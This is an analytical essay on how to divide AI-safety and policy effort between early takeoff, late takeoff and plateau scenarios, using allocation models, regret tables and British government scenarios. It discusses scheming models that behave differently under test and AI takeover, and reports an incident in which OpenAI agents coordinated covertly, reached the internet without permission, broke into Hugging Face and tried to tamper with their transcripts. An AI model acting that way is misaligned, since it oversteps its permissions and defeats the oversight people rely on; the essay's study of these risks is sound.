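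An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang comes closest to testing this on the public. In March 2024, they surveyed 2,440 American adults and gave them different dates for the arrival of transformative AI, from 2026 to 2060 (ScienceBlog, *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*). People given earlier dates were slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but no more likely to support government responses such as retraining (UC Merced, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). A distant date may therefore make people a little calmer without changing the policies they want. However, a forecast of transformative AI in 2060 is not quite a plateau, and people might react differently if they saw AI progress stop.

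Complacency about future AI is a separate problem from complacency about present harms. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, complains that people who want to believe AI is harmless are urging everyone else to "go back to sleep". Someone can be complacent in this sense and still campaign against biased algorithms.

### Why fix anything before superintelligence?

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve everything can be used to justify almost any harm along the way. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who argued that people are not organised to solve climate change, so it makes more sense to build the data centres for an AI that might. A pessimist can also dismiss present harms, reasoning that biased hiring software hardly matters if superintelligence is about to kill everyone.

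Both arguments need near-certainty about timing. Consider a reform that would prevent the same amount of harm each year for twenty years. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives after two years and makes the reform worthless, and otherwise does not arrive within the twenty years. The expected benefit is:

2 + 0.5 × 18 = 11 years' worth

This is 55% of the full benefit. If the chance is 20%, the figure rises to 82%. Forecasters' estimates of an intelligence explosion before 2029 cover roughly this range, so most reforms that are clearly worthwhile without superintelligence remain worthwhile with it. Reforms that take many years to pay back their costs lose the most of their value, and quick ones lose very little.

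Menon and Zhang's results also count against widespread fatalism. People who read about 2026 were no less willing to support retraining, though they should have been if they thought that early AI made it pointless to help workers. But no participant was told that AI would solve unemployment, so the experiment did not test Schmidt's kind of argument.

An experiment on AI and the environment came closer to testing whether optimism about AI breeds complacency. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told some of their 2,142 American participants how AI could save energy and others how much energy it uses. The negative message raised support for regulating AI companies by a statistically significant 5.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The hopeful message lowered support by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant.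 However, it concerned existing technology such as efficient heating, and a promise that superintelligence would end climate change might have a stronger effect.

Climate researchers have long similarly worried that people will stop wanting to cut emissions if they hear that engineers could cool the planet or remove carbon from the air. Merk and Wagner tested this on about 340,000 Facebook users and found little or no effect in either direction, except with extreme messages and messengers. This is modest evidence that hearing about a future technical solution does not usually make the public complacent. The decisions of a few officials and executives may matter more, but none of these experiments studied them.

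### Should governments restrict only what they can measure?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wants safety restrictions "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". In a July 2026 essay for Windows on Theory, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that broad restrictions based on hypothetical risks can make other dangers worse. For example, limiting the best models to a few trusted organisations might prevent some misuse, but it would also give those organisations more power over everyone else.

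Barak thinks that if advanced AI turns out badly, the most likely cause is a "hot mess" of many smaller failures. In one of his examples, job losses turn the public against AI, and a terrorist group then uses AI in an attack. The government panics and restricts new models to national security and research. China begins its own secret programme, and one side eventually attacks while it believes it has a temporary lead. If Barak is right, neglecting unemployment or misuse now would make a later takeoff more dangerous.

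His argument also depends on getting some warning. Barak believes that current models misunderstand instructions or cheat at their tasks but do not secretly pursue unrelated goals, so developers can use AI systems to monitor one another. He accepts that this could change, and that such scheming will become harder to test for as models get better at recognising their situation. He recommends monitoring models throughout training to catch scheming before they are good at hiding it, which works only if models make clumsy attempts before skilful ones.

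Testing cannot measure some risks before they cause harm. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If people then use it ten million times, 30,000 dangerous failures would be consistent with the test results. Even the 0.3% limit assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests, which a scheming model would not do.

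Waiting for measured harm is reasonable when the harm is reversible, as with a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it is a poor rule when the harm could leave people unable to correct the mistake. Governments can still address much of Barak's concern by choosing measures that do not concentrate power. For instance, requiring a company to monitor its own agents is easier to justify on uncertain evidence than giving one agency exclusive control of the best models. Barak has an interest in wide access because his employer sells access to its models, but the danger of concentrated power is real.

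### Where the two kinds of work compete

Part of the competition between work on present harms and work on future risks comes from how "AI safety" is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a hypothetical world in which the term means only preventing catastrophes from future systems. In that world, research on present harms would automatically get lower priority, politicians would consult only experts on catastrophe, and companies could talk about safety while resisting effective rules. A funder can avoid much of this by stating which harms a grant programme covers and giving present harms a separate budget.

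Other conflicts come from the measures themselves, as the table shows.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on the dangers of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Removing bias from training data | Fairer decisions | Probably very little |
| Research on controlling superintelligence | Little, unless the methods also work on current models | Addresses the largest danger |
| Limiting access to the strongest models | Less misuse, but more power for those with access | The same conflict, with more at stake |
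| Keeping records of AI use so that other AI can check them | Helps to catch criminals, but reduces privacy | Helps to catch agents that people no longer control |
| Testing whether models deceive or flatter users | Protects people who rely on them | May give early warning of dangerous goals |

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and argues that people should generally assume that concern about one AI risk does not distract from others. That is a fair conclusion about public concern, and work on deception and flattery does help with both present harms and future risks. But the argument is too optimistic about specialist staff. An engineer who can test a companion chatbot for manipulation may also be one of the few people able to test a new model for scheming, and cannot do both at once. A takeoff would worsen this shortage, because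 new models would arrive faster than governments could train people to test them.

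## How should effort be divided between the scenarios?

The next hour or dollar should go to the scenario where probability multiplied by leverage is highest. Leverage is how much that effort would improve the outcome if the scenario happened. By this rule, an early takeoff should usually get more effort than its probability alone suggests, because few people will have time to prepare for one. It should rarely get all the effort, because each extra person working on it adds less than the one before, and some valuable work takes ten years to produce results.

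### The allocation rule

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for AI that might arrive within 20 years with work for AI that might arrive in the 50 years after that. Nobody knows whether making powerful AI safe would take ten researchers or more than ten thousand. Cotton-Barratt argues that, given this uncertainty, the chance of success should rise roughly with the logarithm of total effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 would then help about as much as going from 100 to 200.

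Consider a planner with a budget B who expects either an early takeoff, within about three years, or a late one, after ten years or more. The planner spends x on work that helps only if takeoff is early, and the rest on work that helps only if it is late. Other people will spend R_E on the early scenario before it arrives, and R_L on the late one. The expected benefit is:

p_E · k_E · ln(R_E + x) + p_L · k_L · ln(R_L + B − x)

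Here p is the probability of each scenario, and k is how much a given percentage increase in effort improves the outcome. The planner should move money towards the early scenario until the last dollar does equal good in both:

p_E · k_E / (R_E + x) = p_L · k_L / (R_L + B − x)

If k is the same in both scenarios and nobody else is working on either, the best split matches the probabilities. Other people's work changes this. Suppose, for illustration, that k is equal and that an early takeoff has a 30% chance and a late one 70%. The planner has 100 units of effort to divide. Others will put 20 units into preparing for an early takeoff and 180 into preparing for a late one, since they will have many more years to do it.

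The planner should then put 70 units of effort into the early takeoff and 30 into the late one. Total effort, including everyone else's, comes to 90 units for the early scenario and 210 for the late one, which matches the ratio of their probabilities. The early scenario gets most of the planner's effort, despite being less likely, because other people give it less than its probability warrants.

The table changes one input at a time.

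| Change to the example | Units for an early takeoff, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No change | 70 |
| An early takeoff has a 20% chance | 40 |
| An early takeoff has a 50% chance | 100 |
| Others spend 60 units on an early takeoff instead of 20 | 42 |
| Others spend 20 units on a late takeoff instead of 180 | 22 |
| Work on a late takeoff is twice as effective (k doubles) | 33 |

Forecasts of an explosion before 2029 range from about 20% to more than 50%, so reasonable people could spend anything from 40 units to the whole budget on the early takeoff. Other people's plans matter just as much. If others were going to spend 20 units on each scenario, the early takeoff should get only 22 units, which is less than it would get if the budget were split in proportion to probability.

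### Planning for a range of dates

Dividing effort makes sense only if the year of takeoff is uncertain, and Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) that nobody has enough evidence to be sure of it. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for early forecasts, had a wide range at the time for when top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

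Ord translates these odds into American presidential terms: a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have had about a two-thirds chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo's team has since moved its dates much earlier, but its November forecast still left a 35–65% chance that such AI would not arrive before 2028.

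Ord's own range is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. The forecast is for "transformative AI", which Ord loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord kept the 2038 median but could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. At the time, METR had not yet published its findings on Anthropic.

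Ord warns officials against two ways of mishandling this uncertainty. One is picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is waiting until the date is clear, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge towards an early arrival, giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone warrants, because it would come while the world is least prepared. Ord suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are close to betting on an early date.

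If AI arrives late, for example in 2035, the world could by then have different leading companies, a much stronger Chinese chip industry, high unemployment and a public with strong views on AI. Plans that depend on today's company leaders or White House would lose much of their value. Specialists might also lose influence if they had spent years warning of a danger that had not yet appeared.

A late arrival would leave time for work that matures slowly, such as founding a research field, training students, building an organisation or rising through a government department. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. So a book would keep about 80% of the value it would have with no time limit. If Kokotajlo's November odds of more than 50% for an explosion before 2029 are right, it would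 keep less than half.

Even a large discount may not change the decision, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. Ord guesses that projects needing five to ten years would remain the best choice about half the time. The evidence for how much slow projects achieve is mostly personal. Ord cofounded Giving What We Can, a charity movement that has grown to more than 10,000 members since 2009, and saw the field of AI governance grow from almost nothing in a decade. Ord chose these examples from successes he took part in, and they do not show how many similar projects failed.

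### Why an early takeoff may offer more leverage

If takeoff came in 2028, nearly everyone who could help would already be working on AI. Today's first-year students would not have graduated, and most governments would not have finished hiring. So each person now in the field would make up a larger share of the total effort than if takeoff came in 2040.

People also know more about what an early takeoff would look like. They can name the companies likely to lead it, study models similar to the ones involved, and meet the officials who would be in charge. The risk of AI seizing control is probably also higher in an early takeoff, because developers would have had less time to make AI safe, so there is more risk to reduce.

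Preparing for 2028 also keeps more options open than preparing for 2040, because someone who wrongly expects the earlier date can still move on to longer projects, while someone who wrongly expects the later one has no time to switch. The argument is weaker for a movement or treaty that needs fifteen years of steady work, since lost time can't be made up later.

To compare the value of work on early and later AI, Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford for estimates. By their median answers, AI within 20 years was 0.22 times as likely as AI in the following five decades, but present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, which would receive a tenth as much total effort. On these estimates, an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario (0.22 × 1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 3.3).

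The result reversed in a second model, where work today attracts more people, who attract still more. A 1% boost to a field then remains a 1% boost however long the field grows, so the early scenario loses the advantage of having less total effort. The comparison depends instead on how much work each problem has received so far. The median answer was that the late scenario had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on the late scenario worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early one.

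Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The individual answers varied so widely that neither result is reliable. Using the lowest answer for every input in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. The probabilities are also out of date, since the "early" period ends in 2035. The models are still useful because they distinguish working on AI safety to solve a problem directly from working on it to bring in people who will solve it later.

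Funders also have to choose between spending money now and investing it to spend later. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that they should probably be spending more now. It named the FTX Foundation as one of the most important funders. The cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation collapsed in November 2022, which shows that a funder may not have as much money in ten years as it expects.

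### Forethought's reply

A project that prevents an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is a good one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) therefore splits leverage into two kinds:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

The note compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, by 2035 and by 2045. Two of its researchers, Mia and Will, separately estimated the value of a future without a takeover in each scenario. Both multiplied the probabilities that people would avoid extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, give power to people with good enough values, and keep thinking carefully about those values. The resulting score is 0 for a takeover and 1 for a near-best future.

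| Researcher | Score if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Mia's separate answers for 2045 in fact multiply to 0.16.)

Both sets of figures are highest for 2035, the middle date. In 2027, a fast takeoff would make it easier for a small group to seize power. By 2045, China would be more likely to lead, and both researchers expect power to be more concentrated if it does. So preventing a takeover in 2035 saves a future worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as preventing one in 2027. To have more leverage, early work must reduce the risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as later work does.

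Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. New organisations need time to hire and train people, and a slower takeoff might later let funders pay for huge numbers of AI researchers. Forethought also expects its own community's resources to keep growing, perhaps by 10–25% a year. Eight years of that growth would multiply them by 2.1 to 6, though governments and other funders would probably spend much more by then too.

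For work that improves the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on timelines of ten years or more. Humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover if it has longer to prepare, so these improvements are more likely to matter.

These comparisons leave out the probability of each scenario, which the allocation rule includes. If automation around 2035 were twice as likely as automation by the end of 2027, early work would have to reduce takeover risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much to be the better choice. Someone who thought 2027 more likely could favour early work even if it reduced the risk by slightly less.

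The scores are weak evidence. Mia's score for 2027 is almost five times Will's, although they agree on which date is best. Both scores depend on political judgments about China and the United States that could look very different in ten years. According to the note, a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put short timelines ahead. The note's more lasting contribution is the extra term in its calculation, because a plan that prevented an AI takeover by giving one company permanent control over everyone would still save very little of the future's value.

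### Which work suits which horizon?

| Time until takeoff | Work that fits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2 years | Internal policy at AI companies; detailed plans for using existing safety methods; research by people who are already experts | It can change decisions within months |
| About 3 to 10 years | New research organisations; policy in China and middle powers; support for junior politicians | People need time to gain skill and influence |
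| More than 10 years | Outreach to students; new academic fields; foundational research | The benefits grow over many years |

Work on American government policy fits all three rows, but its form depends on how much time is left. An official might draft emergency powers if there are two years left, or build an agency if there are ten.

The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that developers keep an "anytime" safety approach, which they could put into practice if powerful AI arrived before 2030. A company with such a plan can also pursue slower research, because its safety work doesn't all depend on having enough time.

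Ord made an earlier case for slow work in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He recommended spending the following decade mainly on choosing a direction, improving skills and growing the field, with more direct work coming later. That decade is over, so by his advice the balance should already have moved towards direct work.

### What can people leave to better AI?

Some problems may become much easier once AI is more capable. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that some problems can be left to superintelligence, provided people align it first. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand helps only until it does. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that shapes people's preferences, because both would probably come late in an intelligence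 explosion.

People cannot leave a problem to superintelligence if the problem arrives first. For example, a political leader or company head might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and more capable AI would be no help later if that person controlled it. AI might also flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before anyone had AI good enough to counter them.

Other problems arise late but can only be solved early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones countries build during a takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last major one had lasted nearly 60 years. Negotiating treaties and training officials take years, and superintelligence might not speed up either very much. Elections and company appointments also decide years in advance who will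 be in charge.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner has much less reason to share. Before a race to superintelligence is decided, the United States and China might each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of them. The expected amounts are equal, so this holds only for a country that dislikes large gambles.

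Preparation can also make AI's help available sooner. Governments can change the rules that stop civil servants from using the best models on sensitive work, and researchers can collect the data needed to train AI for a particular problem. During a rapid takeoff, having that help a few months earlier could make a large difference.

Safety research involves a similar choice about timing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that can pause once to concentrate on safety. In one case, the developer uses a 12-month lead for the pause and moves its research computing to safety, which makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. A later pause lets researchers study stronger models and gives their findings less time to go out of date. But an earlier pause protects people from the models that come between the two dates, so the best date depends on how dangerous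 those models are.

### How does a plateau change the calculation?

Preparing for takeoff has no benefit if AI plateaus permanently, whereas a late takeoff only delays the benefit. Cotton-Barratt left out the case in which powerful AI does not arrive within about 70 years, because present safety work would probably matter less in that case. The omission doesn't distort a comparison between preparing for early and late takeoff, since neither would help if takeoff never came, but it matters for a funder who could instead spend the money on the harms of existing AI.

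Work on existing AI pays off in every scenario, but for different lengths of time. Suppose a programme against AI-assisted fraud does one unit of good a year until a takeoff makes it obsolete. There is a 30% chance of a takeoff after 2 years, a 60% chance of one after 15 years, and a 10% chance of a plateau that lasts the programme's full 30 years. The expected benefit is:

0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 15 + 0.1 × 30 = 12.6 units

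The plateau accounts for 3 of these units, almost a quarter, although it has only a 10% chance. A funder who counted only the programme's value in a plateau would miss the other three quarters.

Plans that rely on later AI also fail if there is a plateau. If a health ministry stopped looking for new antibiotics because it expected AI to find them soon, a plateau would leave it without them. Leaving work to future systems is therefore a bet on takeoff, and it is safest where people could restart the work quickly.

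Planners could not tell at first whether a stall in AI progress was permanent. If they started with a 40% chance that it was, and a temporary stall had a 10% chance of ending each year, the chance that the stall was permanent would rise to 66% after ten years without progress and 85% after twenty. The case for preparing for takeoff would therefore weaken gradually, so it would be a mistake to cut that preparation sharply in the first year.

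Other people's reactions could even strengthen that case for a while. The example at the start assumed that a late takeoff would attract 180 units of work from others. During a long stall, donors might lose interest and researchers might change fields, so that total could be far lower. If it fell faster than the probability of takeoff, each remaining researcher would have more leverage than before.

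### Are the probabilities too uncertain to use?

One can object that nobody should divide a budget using probabilities based on timelines that forecasters change by a year or more in three months. The table at the start seems to support this objection, since raising the chance of an early takeoff from 20% to 50% increases its share of the budget from 40 units to 100.

But the benefit changes much less than the split. For the same example, the next table shows what share of the greatest possible benefit each of three plans would achieve, depending on the true chance of an early takeoff.

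| Plan | If the chance is 10% | If the chance is 30% | If the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on a late takeoff | 98% | 55% | 25% |
| Half on each | 85% | 98% | 84% |
| Everything on an early takeoff | 44% | 96% | 100% |

A planner who knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50% could split the money evenly and still get at least 84% of the possible benefit. This is possible because returns diminish, so the first units spent on a neglected scenario produce most of the benefit. The calculation can therefore rule out extreme plans, but it can't determine whether 40 units is better than 70.

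A funder's spending implies probabilities even if the funder never estimates them. In the example, spending nothing on an early takeoff makes sense only if its chance is below about 7%, so a funder who spends nothing is acting as if the chance were that low. Planners can also compare policies without assigning probabilities, but they still have to decide which scenarios to include.

The objection is stronger against the estimates of leverage than against the probabilities. Forecasters argue about probabilities in public and revise them when evidence arrives, but hardly anyone can check whether a year of research reduces takeover risk more in 2027 or 2035. The answers Cotton-Barratt collected differed by a factor of 20 on a single input.

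High stakes can also make weak estimates easy to overlook. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes the common argument that governments should plan for advanced AI to arrive early because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. The report warns that this argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of spending, since every safety measure might prevent a catastrophe. Rules written too early can burden small companies, discourage open research and block defensive uses of AI. A planner should therefore subtract these harms from the benefits before comparing scenarios.

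### One person and a whole field

A field should spread its effort across the scenarios, but most of its members should each focus on one. In the example, the first 57 units should all go to the early takeoff, because until then every unit does more good there. Someone with only one unit to give has no reason to divide it. The best choice also depends on what a person can do, so it can differ between people who agree on every probability. An engineer at a leading AI company can influence a takeoff next year, while a 16-year-old can't and would do better to spend the time learning.

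If everyone follows the same advice at once, one scenario can get too much of the effort. Suppose ten funders have 10 units each, and each sees that a unit spent preparing for an early takeoff does almost four times as much good as one spent preparing for a late takeoff. If all ten spend their whole budget on the early scenario, it receives 100 units instead of the ideal 70, and a further unit would do about 1.6 times as much good in the late scenario. The funders could avoid this by deciding in turn or sharing their plans.

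Funders also affect one another in ways the formula leaves out. A government that announces a large programme may lead a charity to spend its money elsewhere, or may make the subject respectable and attract new donors. In either case, the R terms depend on the planner's own choice. No planner controls all spending on AI safety, so none can ignore this effect.

In the interview with Wiblin, Ord recommended specialisation for the same reason. A person can reasonably plan for one time horizon, so long as they don't treat it as certain or encourage everyone else to plan for the same one. He applied this to countries too. A European AI project would be pointless if takeoff were two years away, but if it were ten years away, the project could be the most important thing Europe does.

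Whether the field should now move towards early or late work depends on how it already divides its effort, which Ord admits is hard to see in full. Funders could easily make this clearer by stating how many years each grant's work needs before it is useful.

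## Which preparations work in every scenario, and what should trigger a change of plan?

Whether AI stalls or takes off, governments would benefit from better cyber defence, incident reporting, skilled model testers and knowledge of the research inside AI companies. Limits on the pace of AI research help mainly in a takeoff, so governments can design them now and impose them only if a measurement chosen in advance reaches an agreed level. Choosing that measurement is difficult because AI companies hold most of the data. In November 2026 Anthropic decided it had met its own threshold for doubled progress, but it did not publish the forecasts behind the decision.

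### Choosing without agreed probabilities

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, describes a method that starts with a policy, whereas most planning starts with a forecast and then looks for the policy that suits it best. Analysts run the policy through a computer model under a very large number of combinations of assumptions and look for the futures in which it does badly. They then work out what those futures have in common, change the policy to cope with them, and test it again.

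Planners now call this robust decision making, and water agencies in the western United States have used it to prepare for droughts of unknown severity. It produces a list of a policy's weak points instead of a forecast. For example, a test of a new AI regulator might show that it copes with both slow and fast progress unless the leading companies stop releasing their best models. People who disagree about how likely that is can still agree that the regulator needs a way to see unreleased models.

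AI policy researchers have mostly used simpler versions of the method. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations to explore whether an intelligence explosion would happen, but not how any policy would perform in one. The AI Futures Project applies "scenario scrutiny" to its own proposals by writing a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds. It thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test. A single story can expose a missing step, but it can't show how the policy would perform in other futures.

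Planners can also compare policies by their regret:

regret = best score any policy gets in that scenario − this policy's score

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It needs no probabilities, but it does need a list of scenarios and a score for every policy in each.

### The British government's five scenarios

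British officials have had a common set of scenarios since June 2026, when the government published the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The office built them from six uncertainties: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. They update an earlier set, for which the office gave five such uncertainties two extreme outcomes each, making 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

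| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption; job losses in certain sectors; security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Significant adoption; considerable job losses; security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most tasks; labour markets adapt; the economy booms |
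| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | AI pushes people out of most tasks; profits go largely overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Misaligned systems pose severe risks; job losses are widespread; competition pushes safety aside |

AI progress slows in both the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, but only Open Frontier brings serious disruption. So knowing that progress will slow would not tell a minister whether to expect a quiet decade or a wave of AI-assisted crime. Much of the difference comes from how widely people use AI and how well security measures work, both of which governments can influence.

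The office gives no probabilities for its five scenarios. It leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. One of its main findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and none of the scenarios includes a lasting halt, so a department that used only these five would never test its plans against a true plateau.

The office's claim that more data cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind is too strong for AI. METR's data from Anthropic changed several well-known forecasts within days, although much disagreement remained.

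### A small regret table

Suppose a government is choosing between three policies. "Wait" means dealing with each harm once someone has measured it. "Prepare" means building defences, emergency powers and testing capacity now, but limiting AI development only if warning signs appear. "Restrict" means strictly limiting the most advanced AI immediately. The table gives each policy an invented score out of 100 in three of the British scenarios, with its regret in brackets.

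| Policy | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 (0) | 50 (25) | 10 (60) | 60 |
| Prepare | 80 (10) | 75 (0) | 45 (25) | **25** |
| Restrict | 60 (30) | 55 (20) | 70 (0) | 30 |

Prepare is the best choice under minimax regret. It scores highest only in Open Frontier, but it is close to the best option in every other scenario. Its lead over Restrict is only five points, and fairly small changes to the scores reverse the result.

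| Change to the scores | Wait: largest regret | Prepare: largest regret | Restrict: largest regret | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparations turn out weaker (Prepare scores 35 in Take-Off) | 60 | 35 | 30 | Restrict |
| Limits do little economic damage (Restrict scores 75 in Slow Burn) | 60 | 25 | 20 | Restrict |
| Other countries ignore the limits (Restrict scores 30 in Take-Off) | 35 | 10 | 30 | Prepare |
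| Governments can react very quickly (Wait scores 70 in Open Frontier and 60 in Take-Off) | 10 | 25 | 30 | Wait |

Waiting is the better choice only if governments can respond well to a takeoff after it starts. Someone who favours waiting should be able to explain how a legislature would do that.

The rule is also flawed because adding an option the government would reject can change its choice among the others. Suppose a worldwide pause were added that scores 40 in Slow Burn, 45 in Open Frontier and 95 in Take-Off. Its largest regret would be 50, so the government would not choose it. But because 95 would be the new best score in Take-Off, Prepare's largest regret would also rise to 50, while Restrict's would stay at 30. The government would then switch from Prepare to Restrict.

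With the original scores, Restrict beats Prepare on average only if Take-Off has more than a 44% chance. Forecasters put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at anywhere from about 20% to over 50%, so they could accept every score in the table and still disagree about which policy is best. But none of them would choose Wait unless they thought Slow Burn very likely.

### What helps in every scenario?

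Spending on cyber defence, such as replacing old software in hospitals, is the easiest preparation to justify in every scenario. The Government Office for Science warns that AI-enabled attacks could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. In a takeoff, the same defences would also obstruct AI agents that had escaped their developers' control.

Incident reporting also helps in every scenario, because a company can fix a fault it learns about from a competitor. Chan and colleagues describe the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Any company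 that runs large groups of agents would want to know how they did this, whether or not agents become more capable.

Governments also need their own people who can test models. On a plateau, testers would support ordinary consumer protection and help courts decide who was at fault. In a takeoff, they would have only weeks to judge each new model. A government couldn't hire them then, because AI companies would be bidding for the same people.

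AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer every dose of a vaccine. Medical defences therefore have to come early. Better masks, ventilation and vaccine factories would also help against natural pandemics, so they would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

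Chan and colleagues propose three priorities for policymakers, the first of which is visibility into AI companies. They suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research. Economists could use these figures to estimate the returns to research effort much better, and so judge whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI is strong enough to cause runaway progress. Companies could also report how much of their research AI contributes, how fast their algorithms improve, who decides to give AI more responsibility, and which internal systems have caused incidents.

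Current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, citing the American agencies that supervise nuclear plants and banks. If AI progress stalled, these auditors could confirm it, so that governments didn't pay for unnecessary emergency measures.

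### What pays mainly in one scenario?

The second priority, finding ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, is mostly insurance against takeoff. Chan and colleagues list limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, tools for verifying international agreements, and arrangements with data centre operators to pause particular AI research. They also recommend war games that simulate an explosion. Most of this would go unused during a plateau, but designing a verification tool costs far less than stopping research.

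Their third priority, helping society adapt, includes measures for different scenarios. Emergency plans for a loss of control are mainly for takeoff. Rules that keep a government's use of AI within the law are valuable at any level of capability, and so are AI tools that citizens can use to detect and challenge unlawful uses.

Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation in November 2026. Three of them (risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators) would help in every scenario. The other two are speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI generally. These two would achieve little if progress were already slow.

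Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is the most ambitious proposal for a takeoff. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and the world delays building it until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, which lets governments see what is happening and enforce limits, and helps dozens of companies worldwide catch up with the leaders. The countries also enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a name borrowed from nuclear deterrence.

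If superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030, Plan A could give researchers a decade they badly need. If AI was about to plateau, countries would have built an elaborate system of inspection and deterrence to delay superintelligence that wasn't coming. Companies would also have given up their trade secrets, though their customers might benefit from the resulting competition. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but doesn't present it as its best guess about what will happen, and even in its scenario the agreement comes only just in time.

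Slow work, such as founding academic fields, is useful mainly if AI progress is slow. The same is true of much labour policy. A ministry that redesigns apprenticeships around present AI systems is assuming that those systems will still be a reasonable guide to work in the 2030s. In a takeoff, the first apprentices might qualify for jobs that AI already does. Unemployment insurance is a safer choice because it helps people who lose their jobs, whatever the cause and however quickly the losses happen.

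| Preparation | Value if progress slows or stops | Value in a takeoff | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | High | High | Money and skilled staff |
| Incident reporting | High | High | Companies may conceal incidents |
| Evaluation capacity | High | High | Specialists are scarce |
| Visibility into AI research | Moderate | Very high | Leaks could help rivals |
| Tools to verify or enforce limits | Low | High | Governments could abuse them |
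| International slowdown, such as Plan A | Probably negative | Possibly the highest | Lost benefits and a difficult treaty |
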